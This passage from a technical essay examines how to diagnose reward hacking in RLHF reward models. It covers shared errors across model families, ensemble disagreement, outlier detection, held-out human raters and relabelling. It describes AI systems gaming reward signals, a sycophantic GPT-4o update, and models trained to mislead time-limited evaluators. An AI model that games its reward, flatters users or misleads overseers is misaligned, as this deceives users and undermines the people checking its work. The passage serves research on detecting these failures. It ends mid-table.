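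Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, leaned towards communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Their gap from the Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it persisted with 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had used a method designed to preserve the pretrained model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

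The figure of 100,000 is not a general threshold for removing inherited bias. Christian and colleagues measured two groups of words in one-word answers and trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias. The comparisons also probably included very few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the labels did little to constrain those scores. A few hundred comparisons on those answers might have changed the ranking much faster, but nobody tested this.

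If reward models inherit bias from pretraining, that bias matters most where the preference data has gaps. When the labels don't determine an output's score, a reward model relies on associations from pretraining, and ensemble members built on the same pretrained model rely on the same associations. They would then agree about outputs that no rater had judged.

### What a mixed ensemble can expose

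To see what different families add to the test, split the common error in two. Write the error of member $j$ from family $f$ as

$$e_{fj} = c + g_f + u_{fj}$$

where $g_f$ is the part specific to the family and $c$ is now the part that all the families share. In an ensemble from a single family, disagreement reflects only $u_{fj}$. In a mixed ensemble it also reflects $g_f$, so a preference for "Freedom" in the Llama-based members and for "Love" in the Gemma-based ones would show up. It still doesn't reflect $c$, which includes rater bias and any leaning that every family has.

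Suppose the three parts, in the order of the formula, have variances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Five members from one family then have an error correlation of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.08. Five members from five families have a correlation of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.40. The second ensemble is better on both measures, but its average still has an error variance of 0.60, most of which comes from $c$.

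Real reward models show both kinds of error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa. Three shared a training pipeline but had different pretrained models. The test for overconfidence compared wrong answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored the unhedged version higher. Adding the same words to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

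The models differed in how they treated length. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model pad them from about 170 words to about 480. Padding made the DeBERTa-based model much more likely to prefer the correct solution to a wrong one, but it made several newer models less likely to. An ensemble of these five models would therefore show disagreement about padding but not about false confidence.

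Neither result shows where the bias came from. Raters may like confident answers too, and three of the models were trained on labels from the same pipeline. The difference over length might come from the data, since the newer models' developers had curated their comparisons to discourage long answers.

### Mistakes that cross company lines

A mixed ensemble is most useful if the model families make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using public records of hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

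| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more on their wrong answers, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after accounting for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. The members of an ensemble built from the best available models may therefore make especially similar errors.

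Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two independent models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82% of them. The measure divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so an observed agreement of 91% would score 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

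When models were compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the network's architecture might not be enough to restore diversity.

Comparing the models' agreement with random choice, as these studies do, overstates how much of it comes from the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would converge on them too, so part of the agreement comes from the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used data that allow a comparison with people. Nine language models from seven families judged how the sentences in a pair relate, such as whether one follows from the other. They judged 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people,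 and the majority label counted as correct.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The formula behind the last column of the first table gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

so nine models were worth about two independent ones. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4 and 6 across this and two similar datasets. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the correct answers came from the same pool of human labels, but a simulation that allowed for differences in difficulty also left most of the models' shortfall unexplained.

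Using judges from different model families barely helped. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to slightly fewer independent judges than the original nine. On 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent ones.

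When all nine models gave the same answer to a sentence-pair item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Training a policy against an ensemble pushes it toward outputs that the members overrate, so their unanimous approval of those outputs is probably less reliable than their agreement on these ordinary items.

Most of this evidence comes from language models answering questions or judging answers, not from reward models trained on human comparisons. That training might make the models' errors more similar, because they share labels, or less similar in some areas. Still, reward models start from the same kinds of language model, and these results don't suggest that using base models from different companies is enough to make their errors independent.

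*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained against a mixed ensemble. Four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, one of which was the policy itself, judged the policy's solutions to mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept increasing. No rater had compared solutions for this reward, so bias in a preference dataset collected for the task cannot explain the exploit. The result does not prove that all four models shared the same error, because an average can rise when only one or two of them greatly overrate the solutions.

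### Repairing the ensemble test

A mixed ensemble is more informative if it has at least two members from each family, all fine-tuned on the same comparisons, because the developer can then compare disagreement within families to disagreement between them. If Llama-based members all reward made-up references and Gemma-based members all penalize them, the labels did not determine how to score them, and at least one family's score reflects something other than the raters' judgments. If every family rewards them, the cause remains unknown, as it did for the list-formatted answers that persisted with Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles.

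Error overlap is a better basis for choosing model families than who made them. The developer can measure the overlap on problems with known answers, but families that make different errors on those problems may still share a bias toward confident prose.

Checkpoints saved during reward model training give another clue. The gap that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma was largest early in training, so an exploit's score advantage that starts high and fades suggests an inherited leaning more than one learned from the labels. This clue is unreliable in both directions, because the inherited Qwen leaning did not fade, while the WorldPM reward models' reliance on length did fade even though they had learned it from their labels.

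Distance measures take a different approach. They ask how unfamiliar an output is, so they can flag it even when all members agree. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models to compress each response into a short internal representation that keeps what helps predict the labels and discards the rest. They then measured how far a policy's responses lay from those of the starting model. With $z$ for the representation of a response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations, the squared distance is

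$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ has a known distribution, and the developer can flag any response whose distance would be exceeded by fewer than 1% of ordinary responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers.

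That makes the distance promising for detecting exploits, but it does little to identify their cause. An answer with forty made-up references would be an outlier whether the raters liked such lists or had never seen one. A short made-up list might not be an outlier, because it looks like a genuine list and the reward model may represent the two almost identically. Moreover, Miao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model's responses, whereas a coverage gap depends on which responses the raters labelled.

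Sahoo and colleagues measured distance from preference data as the angle between a response's representation and the average representation of the training examples. They found more disagreement close to the training data and attributed it to the low variety of responses there. But distance from an average is a crude measure of coverage. For example, a dataset can contain thousands of answers about history and thousands with reference lists, but none that invents its references.

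Reading the training pairs closest to each exploited output would be more useful for diagnosis. If they all contain genuine references, the raters never judged the exploit, and the reward models' agreement must come from extrapolation. If many contain made-up references, the label audit can show how often the raters preferred the response containing them.

Because of the identification limit, the remaining repair is to have the exploited outputs judged by a source outside the ensemble. Another language model is a doubtful choice for this. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Accuracy explained only part of this. If the outside judge has the same weakness for made-up references as the ensemble, its approval adds little evidence that the outputs are good.

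Even a small number of outside judgements can be useful. Afrin and Shihab tried to guarantee an upper limit on an ensemble's error using outside measures on 80 mathematics problems, but the limits were too loose to be informative in all 855 cases they calculated. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of responses. Deciding between two explanations of one exploit is a much smaller task, though, and a hundred human comparisons would be enough for the made-up references.

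## Asking held-out humans about the exploited outputs

Even if many reward models score an exploited output highly, human raters might not prefer it. To find out, the developer recruits new raters from the same population as the original ones, gives them the same instructions, and shows them exploited outputs next to clean answers to the same prompts.

If the fresh raters prefer the clean answers, the reward model has not learned its raters' preferences correctly, and the developer should look for missing data, an inherited bias or a response-source confound. If they prefer the exploited outputs, the raters themselves hold the preference. The developer still has to judge whether it is a bias, because people may have good reasons to like something such as a numbered list.

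The test can also measure how much each error contributes. Suppose the reward model gives made-up references an average score advantage of 1.5, and fresh raters who don't look references up prefer them 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.405. The reward model then overestimates the raters' preference by about 1.1, and that preference is itself about 1.8 above the intended value of $-1.386$.

### Why ordinary test pairs are not enough

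Developers routinely compare reward models with held-out human labels, but mostly on ordinary responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows how little such a comparison can reveal about exploits. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. The larger of two reward models scored the edited versions higher 82.8% of the time.

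The researchers also optimized policies against an earlier version of their reward model and had labellers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labellers' preference for the policy's summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the predictions and preferences were anti-correlated. The labellers disliked what the policy had learned to write, so the reward model had predicted their preferences wrongly. The researchers point to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of summaries it was trained on.

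Average accuracy on held-out pairs can also mislead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this may happen with benchmark pairs when the policy's outputs differ substantially from them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger relation. The researchers had nine reward models choose training pairs for the same language model, trained one version on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes predicted the final ranking better than any other measure they tried. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst,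 perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. But Arena users supplied both the accuracy labels and the final votes, so an exploit that these users like would improve both the accuracy and the ranking. The researchers also note that other training methods may risk more over-optimization than DPO.

Separate ratings of single answers are a poor substitute for comparisons. Suppose people rate two answers to an easy question 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question 2 and 3. A reward model gives the same four answers 9, 8, 3 and 2. Its scores have a 0.95 correlation with the human ratings, yet it scores the worse answer higher on both questions, because most of the correlation comes from the gap in ratings between the easy and hard questions.

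*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this with an AI judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 within prompts. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. This was partly because the scores were coarse, and the judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons.

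Pairwise votes can hide the same problem. Let $J$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the exploited output and 0 if it does not, and let $O$ record the human vote in the same way. Over prompts $x$, the covariance between them splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(J,O) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[O \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(J,O \mid x)\big]$$

The first part measures agreement about which prompts suit the exploit, and the second measures agreement about different pairs of answers to the same prompt. Best-of-$n$ selection depends on the second part, which a developer cannot estimate from only one pair per prompt. Including several exploited outputs for at least some of the prompts therefore helps.

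### Pairs that differ in one feature

Asking held-out people to compare an exploited output with an independently written clean answer shows whether they prefer the one the reward model scores higher. It doesn't show whether they like the exploit itself, because the two answers usually differ in many other ways. To test that, the developer needs counterfactual pairs, in which the answers differ mainly in the exploited feature.

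If the exploit is made-up references, a script can delete the list without changing the rest of the answer. Adding a version with genuine references would show whether the raters can tell them from made-up ones. Flattery or vagueness runs through the whole text, so a language model has to rewrite the answer to remove it, and the model tends to change other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for such side effects by rewriting each text twice. The language model first changes the feature, then rewrites its own text to change the feature back. *RATE* compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original. If the language model always fixes typos, for example, both rewrites will have their typos fixed.

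One test added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, so that the reward model seemed to penalize opening vowels. One such review scored $-7.6$. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed its typos and raised the score to $-5.6$, which suggests a penalty of 2 for the vowel. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at $-5.6$, so the vowel itself had no effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

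The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. For a held-out human test, both assumptions must also hold for people's preferences. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective, so a developer should read a sample of the pairs before paying anyone to compare them.

### How many comparisons to collect

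As in the label audit, 100 independent comparisons give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. If raters really prefer the exploit 60% of the time, 100 comparisons have only about a 50% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. A 55% preference would require about 400 comparisons for the same chance of detection.

A fixed number of votes gives a more precise estimate when the developer spreads it over more prompts. Suppose raters prefer the exploited output 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. One vote on each of 300 prompts gives a margin of error of 5.7 points. Three votes on each of 100 prompts give a margin of 7.4 points, because votes on the same prompt tend to agree. Repeated votes on some of the pairs are still useful for measuring how consistent the raters are.

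Spreading the work over many people also helps. If ten raters each judge ten pairs, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 votes are worth about 53 independent ones. With three pairs per rater, 100 votes would be worth about 83.

The developer should report individual votes as well as majorities, because majority voting exaggerates a preference. If each rater prefers the exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three prefers it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, so an individual rate of 70% becomes a majority rate of 78%. If the reward model learned from individual labels, the developer should convert the 70% into log-odds and compare the result with the score advantage the model gives the exploit.

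### Five features tested on four reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published comparison of this kind. It covers five features of language models' answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 counterfactual pairs by the double-rewriting method, and three people judged every pair. Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, then scored the pairs. These models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference data.

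The questions for testing length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. For the first four features, crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom chose one answer or a tie and explained their choice in writing. At $1 per judgement, each feature cost about $300 before any platform fees.

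These pairs came from ordinary GPT-4o answers with a feature exaggerated, so the study tests suspected exploits rather than exploits a policy had learned. The table excludes pairs on which the judges tied or split three ways, leaving 85 to 98 pairs per feature.

| Feature | Human majority chose it | Reward models chose it | Reward models disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | about 90% | about 15% |
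| Length | 34% | 60% | at most 44% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less | 41% |
| Vagueness | roughly 10–30% | 61% | over 50% |

The ranges for length and vagueness come from the study's overall averages. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at $-0.12$ with people's choices and $+0.36$ with the reward models' choices.

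People chose the answer with more list structure about as often as the reward models did, so the preference comes from people. The training data show the same preference. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the structured answer was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. More labels of this kind would not reduce the reward models' preference for lists. It is also unclear whether that preference should be reduced, since a list may be the easiest way to read the answer to a short factual question.

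Humans preferred the longer version in only 30 of 89 verdicts, but the reward models chose it 60% of the time. Length was also only weakly related to the labels in the training sample. This looks like an error in the models' estimate of what raters prefer. The rewriting prompt asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed, which produces padding, whereas long answers in ordinary preference data often contain more information. The preference data may have included too few padded answers, or the models may have inherited a preference for length. The human votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

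The reward models chose jargon about half the time, so they did not favour it overall, but they failed to penalize it even though people clearly disliked it. They disagreed with the majority of people in over 50% of pairs. A model that picked jargon at random in 48% of pairs would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices had no useful relation to people's.

In the training sample, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of mixed pairs, which is evidence against a shortage of data as the cause here. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe those labels as human preferences. However, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the collection, and people labelled only 13,930 of its 81,973 pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73% of all the pairs, and GPT-4 labelled about 10%. The crowdworkers were therefore not held-out raters for most of this data.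 A stricter test would have ArmoRM and GPT-4 judge the jargon pairs. If they also favour the answers with jargon, the four reward models learned their labellers' preferences correctly.

The rewriting may also have exaggerated people's dislike of jargon. One prompt asked for technical language suited to experts, and the other asked for simple language that a non-expert could follow. People may have been choosing an unusually plain answer over a technical one, rather than an ordinary answer over the same answer with jargon added.

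On the sycophancy pairs, people were evenly split, and the reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, so the average rates show no exploit. The reward models' 41% disagreement with people on individual pairs is weak evidence of one, because the judges hardly agreed with one another. All three chose the same answer in 19 of 85 pairs (22%), and three people guessing between two answers would do so 25% of the time. For length, the judges were unanimous in only 14 of 89 pairs (16%). Majority verdicts this noisy are poor evidence that a reward model is wrong about a particular pair, although the overall preference for shorter answers is too large to be chance.

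The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They strongly preferred specific answers, while the reward models tended to score vague ones higher. This is good evidence that the reward models were wrong by the standard of experts who knew the purpose of the study. It doesn't show whether ordinary raters would also have preferred the vague answers, which is what the held-out test needs to establish.

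The researchers then retrained the reward models with 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, plus some Chatbot Arena examples for structure and jargon. To make the new pairs, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as preferred. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

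| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. People had liked lists, and retraining reduced the reward models' preference for them, so the models' agreement with people on lists may have got slightly worse. Correcting a preference before asking whether the raters share it carries this risk.

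The improvements show that these reward models can learn to penalize jargon and vagueness from about a thousand pairs, but not that missing data caused the original error. No rater judged the new pairs. The researchers decided in advance which answer should win, and such labels would counter the error whether it came from biased raters or missing data.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

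In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, then withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the results of the company's pre-release tests, one of which closely resembled a held-out human test.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial on their own. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

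Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good too, though none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

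The users in the A/B test came from the same broad population as those whose ratings had supplied the new reward signal, and they saw the trained model's outputs. Their approval suggests that the signal reflected users' preferences accurately. But those preferences differed from the intended standard, OpenAI's published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. This points to rater bias, which more thumbs ratings would probably have reinforced.

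The evidence for this diagnosis is incomplete because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and described its account of the causes as an early assessment. The test compared whole models, so users may have liked the fresher information and tolerated the flattery. Counterfactual pairs, with the same answer in a flattering and a neutral version, would have separated these effects. The balance between reward signals also mattered, since the same user ratings might have done little harm if the primary signal had kept its influence.

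Timing may also have affected the users' verdict. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys praise in one conversation may distrust it after a month. A held-out test that asks about a single answer cannot detect this change, even with the right people and thousands of votes.

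The episode also shows why the choice of raters matters for sycophancy. The crowdworkers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were evenly split on flattery addressed to somebody else, whereas ChatGPT's users judged answers to their own questions. If people like agreement more when they are the ones being agreed with, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, paid raters' judgments would understate how much users reward it.

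### When fresh raters are a poor match for the original ones

Fresh raters can disagree with a reward model that correctly learned the original raters' preferences if they come from a different population or are given different instructions or a different interface. Bharadwaj and colleagues required a written reason for every choice and warned that they would reject careless work. If the original raters had clicked through pairs without giving reasons, such instructions would make the fresh raters more careful. The fresh raters might then reject an exploit that the original raters would have liked, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the reward model had learned the original raters' preferences incorrectly. An interface that turns references into clickable links could have the same effect.

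The developer can check whether fresh raters judge the way the original raters did by mixing ordinary training pairs into the test. If two original raters agreed on 72% of such pairs, fresh raters from the same population should agree with the original labels about as often. If they agree on only 60%, something about the raters or the task has changed. A sample of 400 pairs is enough to detect a drop of that size. The ordinary pairs also make the exploit less conspicuous, since a rater who sees forty answers in a row with the same kind of reference list may become suspicious of it when the original raters did not.

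Disagreement between a reward model and a human majority also means less when people disagree among themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that, for answers to open-ended questions, ratings from models, including reward models, matched human ratings less well on the answers that divided annotators most. Some of that mismatch is unavoidable, because a divided group gives the reward model no clear preference to predict. The developer should report ties and split votes for the exploited pairs, since leaving them out makes the human preference look clearer than it is.

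Shared working conditions could cause a different problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation and postpone practical advice. They have no data from preference raters to support this. Public evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is relevant because the same vendors may staff both kinds of work and move workers between them.

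If the hypothesis is right that strain makes raters prefer validating answers, the result of a held-out test depends on where the new raters work. Raters from the same vendor, under the same strain, would show the same preference. The developer would correctly attribute it to the raters but might mistake it for a stable taste, when shorter shifts or different assignments could change it. Rested raters from elsewhere would reject the validating answers, and the developer might blame the reward model for a preference that was in its labels.

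Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, and whether the resulting models offer more validation on prompts about distress or loneliness but little more on neutral questions. A similar rise in warmth on all prompts would instead suggest general training towards a friendly tone. Checking the link with exposure requires records of individual raters, which outsiders rarely have. A developer could randomly assign the same pairs to the start or end of raters' shifts and compare the votes, although this would detect only changes within a day.

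Even a perfectly matched group will miss what the original raters could not notice. Raters without time to look up references will prefer made-up ones in the held-out test, just as they did in the training data, so the developer would still need someone to check whether the references exist.

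## Relabelling with stronger or better-informed evaluators

New raters who work the way the original raters did will miss the same things. The developer can find these errors by giving already-judged pairs to a reference evaluator, a judge with more expertise, time, information or tools, and counting how often the new label contradicts the old one. If the evaluator mostly overturns choices that favoured the exploit, the raters were probably biased. If the evaluator overturns choices in both directions about equally, the raters were inconsistent but not biased on this point.

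A reference evaluator can be a specialist, an ordinary rater given an hour and a search engine, an answer key, or another AI model. Each can be wrong in its own way, and those errors make the test less reliable.

### Choosing the pairs and hiding the labels

The most informative pairs to relabel are those where the raters and the reward model both preferred the exploited response, because comparing the raters with the reward model cannot reveal a mistake they share. Methods for cleaning preference data often target disagreements instead. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that its model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. It then trained language models with DPO on the labels before and after flipping. With the flips, the win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries.

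Flipping labels that contradict the reward model's scores can remove accidental errors. But if the model has learned to score made-up references highly, its scores match the labels that favour them, so this method would not correct those labels.

The relabelled pairs also have to contain the exploit. If the training data has no made-up references, the developer can relabel the pairs from the held-out human test, which ordinary raters have already judged.

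The evaluator should see neither the original label nor the reward model's scores, and the order of the responses should be random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when their stated preferences had been swapped. People asked to confirm an existing label may accept a wrong one just as readily.

The same batch should include two controls. The first is a set of ordinary pairs, in which neither response shows the exploit, to measure how often the reference evaluator disagrees with the raters in general. The second is a set of repeat labels from a second ordinary rater and a second reference evaluator, to measure how often two raters, or two evaluators, disagree with each other.

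### Telling bias from noise

Suppose an ordinary rater chooses the exploited response in a pair with probability $p$. If two such raters judge the pair independently, the probability that the first chooses the exploited response and the second the clean one is $p(1-p)$. The reverse is equally likely, so noise flips labels equally often in both directions, however strongly the raters favour the exploit.

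Now let the second label come from a reference evaluator who chooses the exploited response with probability $q$. The difference between the two kinds of flip is

$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

So the net flips against the exploit measure how much less the evaluator likes it than the raters do. For the made-up references, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, 100 mixed pairs would give on average:

| Second label from | Flips from exploited to clean | Flips from clean to exploited | Net flips against the exploit |
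|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary rater | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| An evaluator who looks references up | 48 | 8 | 40 |

The totals are similar (48 and 56 flips), so a developer who counted only the total could miss the bias. If the 56 flips had gone in random directions, the net count would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{56}$, or about 7.5, so a net count of 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

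This comparison requires a sample that includes pairs the exploited response lost. If the developer relabels only pairs that response won, every flip goes against the exploit, so the direction of the flips is uninformative. The developer can then distinguish rater bias from random labelling error only by comparing the reference evaluator's labels with repeat labels from ordinary raters. In the example, a second ordinary rater would overturn 40% of those wins, and the reference evaluator would overturn 80%.

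An evaluator who shares the raters' preferences but makes fewer slips can also produce one-sided flips, because random slips pull a win rate towards 50%. In the earlier example, accidental clicks raised a feature's win rate from 20% to 32%, so a careful evaluator would produce 12 net flips per 100 pairs against a feature the raters already disliked. If the original raters chose the exploit in more than half of its comparisons, fewer slips would raise its win rate, so a fall must have another explanation.

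### A blind relabelling of HH-RLHF

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this kind on real preference data. They trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, then looked for labels that might reflect a liking for long or sycophantic answers.

The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a chosen set of validation pairs would change if one training pair were given slightly more weight. To detect length bias, they used validation pairs in which the preferred response was always short and helpful. Training pairs that raised the error on this set were suspect, because they trained the reward model to undervalue such responses. In a trial where the researchers deliberately flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, a flipped pair ranked as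 more suspect than an unflipped one about 80% of the time. About 50 validation pairs were enough, so an expert could label such a set in a few hours.

To check the original labels, four people, including two of the study's authors, then judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones. They saw the responses in shuffled order, without the original labels, and could call a tie.

| Pairs | Original label judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
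|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Most suspect for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one suspect pair, a user locked out of a car asked whom to call. The original rater preferred a longer answer about a jump-start app over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

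Without the random pairs as a control, a developer might attribute 55 wrong labels to sycophancy, although 33 of 100 random labels in the same experiment also looked wrong. The two random samples differed by 20 labels even though both came from the same part of HH-RLHF, so borrowing a control figure from another experiment would be unwise.

Min and colleagues conclude that biased labels are not uncommon in the dataset. They found many wrong labels that favour longer answers, but their search would also have picked up accidental clicks on long, bad answers. To show that the raters leaned towards length, the researchers would also have had to search for labels that wrongly favour shorter answers and find fewer of them.

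### How much experts disagree with each other

Experts also disagree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. If an expert relabels a developer's pairs and changes half the labels, a second expert might change just as many of the first expert's labels.

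Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

Even this does not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If each of the four people independently had an 80% chance of choosing the better response, with no ties, the two groups would still have opposite winners in 11% of the pairs on which each group agreed internally. Jha also did not report whether the experts favoured any particular feature less than the crowdworkers did, and a diagnosis of rater bias depends on that.

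The rule for resolving split votes can greatly change the result. Jha found that the share of all MultiPref comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing any new labels.

Averaging hides most of these differences. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six language models identically, even though they disagreed about many individual pairs. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so matching rankings are not a reason to skip relabelling.

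### Raters with a time limit and an answer key

On tasks with known answers, an answer key can serve as the reference evaluator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to measure how often people with little time approved wrong outputs. The models were small and are now old, but the design is still useful.

In the question-answering task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, recruited through a freelancing site, had three minutes to judge each output with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write tests. Each task had 250 questions, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

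The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one made for the task and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The table gives the raters' errors before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | All errors, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
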